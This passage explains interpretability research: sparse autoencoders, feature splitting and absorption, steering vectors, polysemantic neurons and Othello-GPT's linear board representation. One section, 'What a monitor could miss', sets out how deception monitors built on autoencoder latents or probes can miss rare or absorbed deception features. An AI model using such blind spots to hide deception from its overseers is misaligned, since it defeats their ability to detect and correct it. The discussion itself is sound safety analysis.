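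The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Suppose x is exactly 3 times one dictionary direction and α is 0.4. The loss is then (3 − c)² + 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 2.8 rather than 3. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared TopK with other designs on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 131,072 directions. At a given sparsity, TopK reconstructions damaged the language model's predictions least.

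### From apostrophes to the Golden Gate Bridge

Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to test how interpretable their latents were. The model read passages that activated a latent, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other passages. A latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one described as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the dictionary's directions scored far better in the early layers than individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods, but they had almost no advantage in the final layer.

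Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the model. One latent responded only to apostrophes, and removing its direction from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, which often follows an apostrophe. In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They also ran it with a different name in place of Bob, then copied latent values from that run into the original one until the predictions matched. This took fewer and smaller changes than the same procedure with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

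In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. As Lee and colleagues recount, Templeton's team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation steered the model's output towards the bridge. Other features corresponded to security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy and deception.

These experiments support the weak version of the hypothesis better than most probing studies do, because researchers did not specify the features in advance. But Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A dictionary can therefore score well without containing the features that the model uses.

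### The error that remains

No dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly. The error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the OpenAI researchers found that a curve fits this trend much better if it levels off above zero, with some error remaining at any dictionary size. They suggested unstructured noise as one possible cause. Another could be features stored nonlinearly, which a sum of a few directions may never capture.

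In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this remaining error using published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models and about 247,000 activation vectors. For each vector x, they computed the error e = x − x̂. They fitted a matrix B so that Bx predicted e as closely as possible, and tested it on held-out vectors. This divides the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx.

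The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was easier to predict. A single weighted sum of the activations explained 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Larger autoencoders also tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. If these trends continue, making dictionaries larger will not remove the nonlinear part.

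The nonlinear part of the error is the part that no weighted sum of the activations predicts, and it need not consist of nonlinear features. Suppose a model stores a feature in a plane of its own, with the feature's values arranged in a circle, and the dictionary misses the plane entirely. The error is then the part of x that lies in that plane. A linear map can compute that part exactly from x, whatever shape the values form, so the missed feature ends up in the linear part of the error.

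The autoencoder's own mistakes are more likely to end up in the nonlinear part. For example, it may activate the wrong latent because of interference, or give the right latent the wrong value. These mistakes come from a nonlinear calculation, so a weighted sum of the activations predicts them poorly.

Engels and colleagues tested this interpretation on artificial activations. They took an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, and fed them back in as inputs. They added random noise to these inputs to imitate content that the dictionary cannot learn, and to the outputs to imitate the autoencoder's mistakes. Their estimate of the mistakes, based on the nonlinear part, correlated at 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise. They therefore suspect that the nonlinear part is mostly mistakes. But random noise is a crude stand-in for a structured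 nonlinear feature, and the method worked less well when they built the artificial activations from random directions.

Two other experiments fit this interpretation, though the second complicates it. In the first, a new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features that the first dictionary missed. In the second experiment, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of directions for each vector. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main source of the mistakes.

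They found that a weighted sum of the entries of x predicts the squared length of x almost perfectly. This favors linear storage, because we would expect it if x were a sum of features that are either on or off and whose directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and strengths 2 and 3 when active. The dot product of x with 2f₁ + 3f₂ is 4 when only the first is active, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, which equals the squared length of x in each case. However, strong features contribute most to the length, so we can learn little from this result about how a model stores weak ones.

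We therefore can't tell from the unexplained error whether there are nonlinear features. Some of the error probably comes from rare linear features. Engels and colleagues cite Templeton's finding that one can predict whether a dictionary learns a latent for a chemical element, city or animal from how often that concept occurs.

### One feature, many latents

Even when the reconstruction is accurate, the latents may not match the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The model may distinguish these cases, or the autoencoder may have broken up a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting.

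A feature that needs more than one dimension is likely to be split. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) analyses how many directions a dictionary needs to cover such a feature. If the feature's values form a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder can use only one latent for it at a time, each direction covers only the nearby part of the circle. The dictionary needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error below 0.1 everywhere, and 315 to keep it below 0.01. If two latents can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point exactly.

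The sparsity penalty encourages splitting even when a few directions would be enough. A point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions, needs a latent of about 0.71 for each, which adds up to about 1.41. With an extra direction pointing at it, a single latent of 1 reconstructs the point at a lower penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such directions lowers the loss for autoencoders with this penalty. Their proof does not cover TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty.

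Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that ages, temperatures, colours and years lie along smooth curves or surfaces in its activation space, each of which fits into a few dimensions. But the five types of autoencoder they trained, including TopK, needed many more latents than dimensions to reconstruct these shapes. Most latents covered only part of a shape. Among the latents for years, some responded to particular final digits, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone who inspects one latent at a time will therefore not see a representation of the year, even though the dictionary may preserve all the information about it.

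A dictionary can also obscure a feature that the model stores linearly. Suppose it has a latent for "begins with L" and another for "London". On the word "London", the autoencoder can use fewer latents if the London latent also includes the direction for the first letter. The "begins with L" latent then stays off, an effect called feature absorption. Such gaps result from training the autoencoder to be sparse, so they are not evidence that the model stores the feature nonlinearly.

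### A dictionary of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi propose SASA, an autoencoder that assigns each feature a group of directions instead of a single one. Its dictionary for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions. For each token, the encoder computes six numbers per group, treats them as a vector, and keeps the 20 groups with the longest vectors. A feature can vary in up to six dimensions without needing latents outside its group. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary.

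They compared SASA with three autoencoders that use single directions, giving all of them the same number of directions and the same average number of active values. For each measure, the table shows the best result among those three.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Best single-direction autoencoder | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
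| Mean absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept families include months, countries, colours and animals. To test whether the dictionary keeps a family together, Dalili and Mahdavi tried to identify the particular member, such as March, from one SASA group or from up to six ordinary latents. The SASA group worked better, which suggests that much of the splitting in ordinary dictionaries comes from requiring one direction per feature. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, almost as high as for the best ordinary autoencoder.

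SASA's reconstructions are worse, however. They lose 1.3% of the model's performance, compared with 0.3% for the best alternative. Its groups are also harder to describe in words. For example, one responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its space.

The groups affect the model's output. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral-7B sentences that called for the name of a month and removed the part of the activation vector lying in the month group's subspace. The probability that the model would name a month fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. The remaining 40.9% suggests that other parts of the activation vector also made a month more likely. In other sentences, adding a vector from the month group raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while adding random vectors or vectors from unrelated groups raised it to at most 8.3%.

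SASA is still a largely linear method. It allows a feature to have more than one dimension, but it assumes that each activation vector is a sum of separate parts, each lying in a flat subspace. It could still miss information that the network does not encode as such a sum.

### Why steering is unreliable

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to produce more of a behaviour. It often works on average but has little effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual inputs, although it should work reliably if the behaviour corresponds to that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why some behaviours are easier to steer than others.

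Braun used pairs of inputs that differ only in the answer at the end. To study a preference for immediate rewards, for example, one question offers $10 now or $100 in a week. One input in the pair ends with the letter for the immediate reward, and the other with the letter for the delayed one. Braun recorded the activation vectors at these letters in the 13th of the 32 layers of Llama 2-7B-Chat. The steering vector is

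s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

where a⁺ is the activation vector for the answer that shows the behaviour and a⁻ is the one for the other answer. Braun computed a steering vector from 250 pairs for each of 36 behaviours, added it to the same layer while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the target answer.

Steering worked better when the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻ pointed in similar directions. They lay close to the steering vector for the six most steerable behaviours but were much more scattered for the six least steerable, with some almost perpendicular to the steering vector. The average of scattered vectors may not resemble any of them. For example, if 250 differences of equal length were all perpendicular to one another, each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with their average, where 1 means the same direction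 and 0 means perpendicular.

Steering also worked better when the activation vectors for the two answers formed separate clusters along the steering direction. When the clusters overlapped, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on more of the test questions. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, which produced steering vectors with different directions but similar overall performance. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

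Braun concludes that a fixed shift is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. That would explain the pattern, but the correlations are also consistent with other explanations. A dataset may mix several behaviours, each with its own direction, or test something that the model doesn't represent as a single feature. One of Braun's diagrams shows another possibility, in which two clusters overlap along the line between their averages but a different linear classifier separates them well. The behaviour is then linearly readable, but averaging has picked a poor direction. Earlier research by Daniel Tan and colleagues, which Braun describes, found that part of the unreliability came from models favouring particular answers, such as "A" over "B".

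Bhalla and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of why steering with a single latent often fails for features that lie along a curve. The latent's direction matches only one part of the curve, so adding more of it pushes the activation vector off the curve instead of along it. When they moved activations step by step between the average activations for neighbouring values of the feature, the model's output changed smoothly. This suggests that some steering failures come from following a straight line where the model uses a curved path.

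### What a monitor could miss

Someone checking whether a model is being deceptive could watch the latents that seem to represent deception. If these latents activate, that is a reason to investigate, but inactivity is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In the GPT-2 test above, even the best single-direction autoencoder fully absorbed the first letter in 21.4% of cases, so watching only the main latents for a letter would have missed it in those cases.

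A dictionary can have a high reconstruction score and still miss an important feature, because the score is an average over ordinary text. If a model deceives people once in a million tokens, it could do so through a feature whose omission would barely change the score. The feature might also be too rare for the dictionary to learn, even if the model stores it as a direction.

Linear probes avoid some of these problems because researchers train them on labelled examples of the feature they want to detect. But realistic examples of a capable model's deception are hard to get, and a probe's failure is still weak evidence that the information is absent. The probe can miss information stored nonlinearly, or it can fail because its labels describe a different property from the one the network stores, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello.

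A nonlinear probe can detect more, but its successes are harder to interpret. Suppose a layer stores the positions of two switches, each along its own direction. A nonlinear probe could be trained to detect whether exactly one switch is on, even if the network never computes this. The probe would have computed the answer itself from information the network stores linearly. Researchers would still need an intervention to show that the network uses such a feature.

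## The cat-and-car neuron: does superposition explain mixed neurons?

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed too muddled to study. Their standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues attributed this to superposition in *Zoom In*. Anthropic (2023) later used the neuron as its first example of why single neurons are the wrong unit to study. In October 2026 Cammarata rejected the superposition explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that this neuron has a single theme and that most neurons in modern networks do too.

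### Why it looked like superposition

Cats and cars seem unrelated, and a photograph rarely shows both in the same place. The toy model showed that features that rarely occur together can share dimensions with little added error. A network with too few neurons for its features could therefore use one neuron for both cats and cars, and use other neurons to tell them apart. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, another to cats and trees, and another to cars and flowers. A cat then produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and a car produces (1, 0, 1), so a later layer can distinguish them even though neither has its own neuron.

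Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit (a set of neurons and the weights that connect them) that seemed to show a network doing this. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread across several neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it.

If networks work this way, the mixtures are close to arbitrary. The network could have paired cats with almost anything that rarely appears beside them, so knowing one thing a neuron responds to tells us little about the others. Researchers would then have to untangle the features with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, before they could study anything else.

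The case for mixed neurons rests on more than this one example. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, lists many others. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. Some vision neurons respond to both poetry and dice.

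### A V shape and a branching neuron

Cammarata went back to the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and found that they share a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. This explanation also predicts fairly well how the neuron responds to other images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames to the list and says that rounded shapes have the opposite effect on the neuron.

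According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, not simply the V they share. This claim is weaker than the one that first attracted attention, but it still contradicts the idea that the network paired cats with cars arbitrarily.

Cammarata also rejects the earlier account of the dog neurons. No later neuron reads the combination that supposedly stored the car, so the network gains no storage from it. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published another circuit with the structure that account describes.

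The essay proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

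The two theories predict different results when a network has too few neurons. Under superposition, the network should pack more unrelated things together. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had many neurons for specific kinds of car. The basic toy model could not have shown this, because its features are independent random numbers and no coarser concept could replace them.

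These versions also included architectural changes that researchers have introduced since 2014 to help deep networks learn. When their size and training data matched the original's, Cammarata judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the main reason the original layer was so hard to interpret.

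*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found contrary evidence in the same network by applying sparse autoencoders to its early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and found curve detectors that were not visible in any single neuron. This need not be superposition, since a feature can be spread over several neurons even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. But someone who studied InceptionV1 one neuron at a time would have missed some of its features.

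### How the audits judged a neuron

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron in this kind of model computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the two results, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata judged the positive and negative ends, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

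Counting clean poles makes the result look better than counting clean neurons would. A neuron that responds to French at one pole and to tax law at the other has two clean poles, but most people would call it mixed. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The tools can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because it often fires just before the word "boat", and the auditing tool had looked only at the preceding text. In some smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations were not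 arbitrary mixtures.

In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about four percentage points, too small to explain the difference.

A change of standard probably explains much of it. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, the 1.7% consisted of 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation that captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activity. A neuron can easily have one main meaning and still fail that test. For example, "the *Titanic*" might describe everything that strongly activates a neuron but predict none of its small activations on ordinary text. We therefore don't know how many of the 500 neurons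 would pass the 2023 test with a better explanation.

### Nanda's objections and the companion paper

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron's history connects "iy" to "do it yourself", but predicting when the neuron fires still requires knowing about both. Whether it has one meaning depends on whether we are asking how it came to respond to both or what it responds to now.

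Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers would therefore have to explain how neurons combine into circuits as well as what each one responds to.

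Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, partly answers these objections. It defines a neuron's function by its circuits, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and then groups these circuits into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes.

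This model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. To test whether weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in those blocks and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This reasonably supports the earlier audit's focus on strong activations, although average loss can also hide changes in rare behaviour.

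They also tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons fire. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A separate model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test. If half the passages activate the neuron, and 5% of those do so through a mode that the description omits, a model that judges every other passage correctly will still score 97.5%.

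A harder test was to switch a neuron off and substitute activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A later replication suggests that the sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of its neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above 7.8%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, so explaining a larger model's prediction means accounting for many more neurons.

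### Judging a neuron by what it writes

A neuron that responds to many things may still have only one effect. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these output vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

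One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks mixed when judged only by its inputs, and an existing automated description based on when it fires doesn't mention John.

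In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out neurons that serve one purpose at their positive pole and an unrelated one at their negative pole, because they wouldn't do both at once. Earlier researchers had found that facts were spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap also usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

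A neuron can also seem to combine unrelated concepts because they share a word. For example, a neuron may fire for both "lender" and "riverside" because both are meanings of "bank", but standard measures would attribute the overlap to superposition. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) investigate how much of the apparent superposition in language models comes from such shared words.

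Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of the sparse autoencoders meant to replace them, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. This removes one reason for training sparse autoencoders, which were expected to need fewer active units to describe a computation. It doesn't settle whether neurons or latents are easier to understand, and a short list of neurons is not much use if nobody can tell what they do.

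Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs, used as steering vectors, worked about as well as trained steering vectors.

### Mixed neurons, too many features, and directions

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes three claims: that neurons are mixed, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and that features are directions. Researchers observe the first, called polysemanticity, in neurons. Superposition is one explanation for it and requires the other two claims to be true, so mixed neurons alone don't show that representations are linear.

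Neurons can be mixed when there are plenty of dimensions to go round. The post gives the example of a network that has to multiply two independent numbers, x and y. Its neurons can't multiply directly, but they can approximate a square by adding up several straight-line pieces, and

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

If x is 3 and y is 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. So a natural solution is for some neurons to respond to x + y and others to x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and might suspect superposition, even though the network has only two quantities to represent and may have dozens of neurons. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the real features and that the neurons aren't mixed.

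Neurons can also be mixed because the features aren't directions. Ten neurons that are each either on or off can form 1,024 patterns, so a network could memorise 1,024 unrelated items by assigning one pattern to each. Every neuron would then be on for half of the items. Although there would be far more items than dimensions, this isn't superposition, because the patterns don't add. The sum of 1100000000 and 0011000000 is 1111000000, which represents some other item rather than the first two together. According to the post, the extreme versions of such codes in the theoretical literature are too fragile for training to produce, but something similar is conceivable when a network has to memorise a lot of unstructured data.

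Its author had no demonstration of mixed neurons without superposition in a real model, and thought superposition probably caused a substantial fraction of the mixing. The 2026 evidence makes that fraction look smaller, because the V-shape and "John" neurons have unifying explanations that don't require a shortage of dimensions. But these neurons aren't evidence against concepts being represented as directions. If a neuron responds to a single concept, the neuron's own direction in the layer's activation space represents that concept.

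Features also don't have to be things that people can easily name. Smith points out that every feature could be a direction, with many in superposition, and a large share could still match no concept that humans find interpretable. A comment on the LessWrong post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. It rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The researcher calls it polysemantic because they don't know the single concept that covers both cases.

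### From clean neurons to a crowded stream

MLP neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they write to. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 192 neurons for each of its stream's 1,600 dimensions. Each neuron adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, so their combined output is a linear representation with neurons in place of features. If we count each neuron's activation as a separate feature, the stream is in superposition even if every neuron responds to only one thing.

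Later layers probably can't read all of those activations separately. Halfway through GPT-2 XL, 153,600 neurons could have written to the stream. Suppose that 5% of them are active at equal strength and that their output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. Together, the 7,680 active neurons would produce a false signal of about √(7680/1600) ≈ 2.2 in the readout for any other neuron, compared with a true signal of 1 when that neuron is active.

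Real output vectors aren't random, and the model may not need to keep the neurons' contributions apart. Many neurons could write along the same direction, and the stream would then hold far fewer features than there are neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes this more plausible because an early neuron and a late one could add "John" in the same way. The output vectors of related neurons could also form a shape. Twelve neurons, one for each month, could write vectors arranged in a circle, so that the stream would represent the month in two dimensions. An audit would find the same twelve clean neurons whether their vectors formed a circle or pointed in twelve perpendicular directions.

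Repeating the audit on the stream wouldn't help much, because its individual coordinates should have no special meaning. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, reports that in practice they do have some, but provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A side effect of the training algorithm gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to stand for features such as French or royalty. Researchers have to probe the stream and intervene on it directly to find out how it stores a feature.

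## The Othello board: a nonlinear representation that turned out to be linear

A small transformer trained on the board game Othello once looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Its residual stream contained the position of every disc, but researchers could read the discs' colours only with a nonlinear probe. The following year, a linear probe worked almost perfectly when researchers trained it to classify each disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

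### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change several distant tiles, so it is hard to work out the current board from a list of moves.

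*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tile names such as "E3", and the network learned to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a second network had an error rate of 0.02% even though its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

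Li and colleagues tested whether the network tracked the board by training probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles at every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons misclassified only 1.7% at its best layer. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probe's error rate was about 26%, barely better than a linear probe's, so its success on the trained network depended on something the network had learned in training.

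They also adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one tile changed, and repeated this at each later layer. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, so the network seemed to store the board nonlinearly and use it to predict moves.

### Mine and theirs

Another possible explanation was that the network stored simpler features linearly and the nonlinear probe computed the colours from them. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had predicted this, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Nanda settled the question in about 20 hours of work and learned of their disagreement only afterwards.

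The clue came from individual neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black normally plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each tile as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first layer they probed to 99.6% at the best one. When the labels were black, white and empty, linear probes reached only 62–75%, while nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

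The linear probes for colour probably learned little except which tiles were empty. In Li's data, about 53% of tiles were empty. A probe that identified every empty tile and assigned colours at random to the rest would be right on 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 77%. Li's linear probes reached about 80%, and Nanda's reached 75%.

### Why colour is an XOR

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black or white. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

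| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (t = 1) | Mine (m = 1) | Black |
| Black (t = 1) | Theirs (m = −1) | White |
| White (t = −1) | Mine (m = 1) | White |
| White (t = −1) | Theirs (m = −1) | Black |

The disc is white when exactly one of the statements "black is about to move" and "the disc is mine" is true. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two statements.

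As with the two switches in the earlier example, no weighted sum gives the answer, even if the sum only has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For any sum pm + qt + r, the values in the two black rows add up to 2r, so r would have to be positive. The values in the two white rows also add up to 2r, so r would also have to be negative, which is impossible.

Two ReLU neurons are again enough, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe learned to compute something like this.

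Following one disc also shows the failure. If a black disc stays on F5 for four moves, it counts as "mine", "theirs", "mine" and "theirs" in turn. The activation vector moves back and forth along the same direction while the disc's colour stays the same.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses these directions. They added them to the residual stream in 1,000 test positions. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, for example, they added the "mine" direction for that tile at each layer. They counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top predictions and any legal moves missing from them, judging both by the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 they got with Li's more complicated method.

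The success of the earlier intervention therefore did not show that the representation was nonlinear. A procedure that can change the activation vector in any way that gives the desired output from a nonlinear probe can also move the vector along a linear direction that nobody has identified.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear code for the board and changed the network's moves by intervening on it. That experiment suggests that the network develops the code and starts to use it about halfway through its layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the finding that networks can learn the board from moves alone. It trained seven kinds of language model on the game and recovered board positions with up to 99% accuracy, although this result doesn't depend on the code being linear.

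### What the network gains from this code

The rule for legal moves is the same for both players when we describe the board in terms of "mine" and "theirs". On closer inspection, the neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond when one tile was empty, the next tile along the diagonal was "theirs" and the one after that was "mine". This pattern makes the empty tile a legal move, so one neuron can detect it for both players. If the stream stored black and white instead, the network would need a separate neuron for each player, and each would also have to take account of whose turn it was.

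The code still takes up a lot of room. Each tile has three possible states, which two directions can distinguish, so 64 tiles need 128 directions in a stream with 512 dimensions. Nanda thinks the network probably uses superposition to reduce the space this takes. Using so much space is worthwhile because almost everything the network has to predict depends on the board. A language model that only occasionally processes a board game would benefit much less from it.

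### Can the hypothesis fail?

The discovery supported the linear representation hypothesis, but it also showed how defenders of the hypothesis could explain away any failed linear probe. They can suggest that the network stores a different feature and keep looking until they find one that a linear probe can recover.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. For distances of 1, 2 and 3, the activations are 1, 4 and 9. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

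The new Othello features passed tests they could have failed. Olah made his prediction before the search, which makes the result more convincing than an explanation invented afterwards. The same directions also had to work for both players, and adding them had to change the moves in the right way. These tests support one particular choice of features, but they don't establish what result would count against the hypothesis in general.

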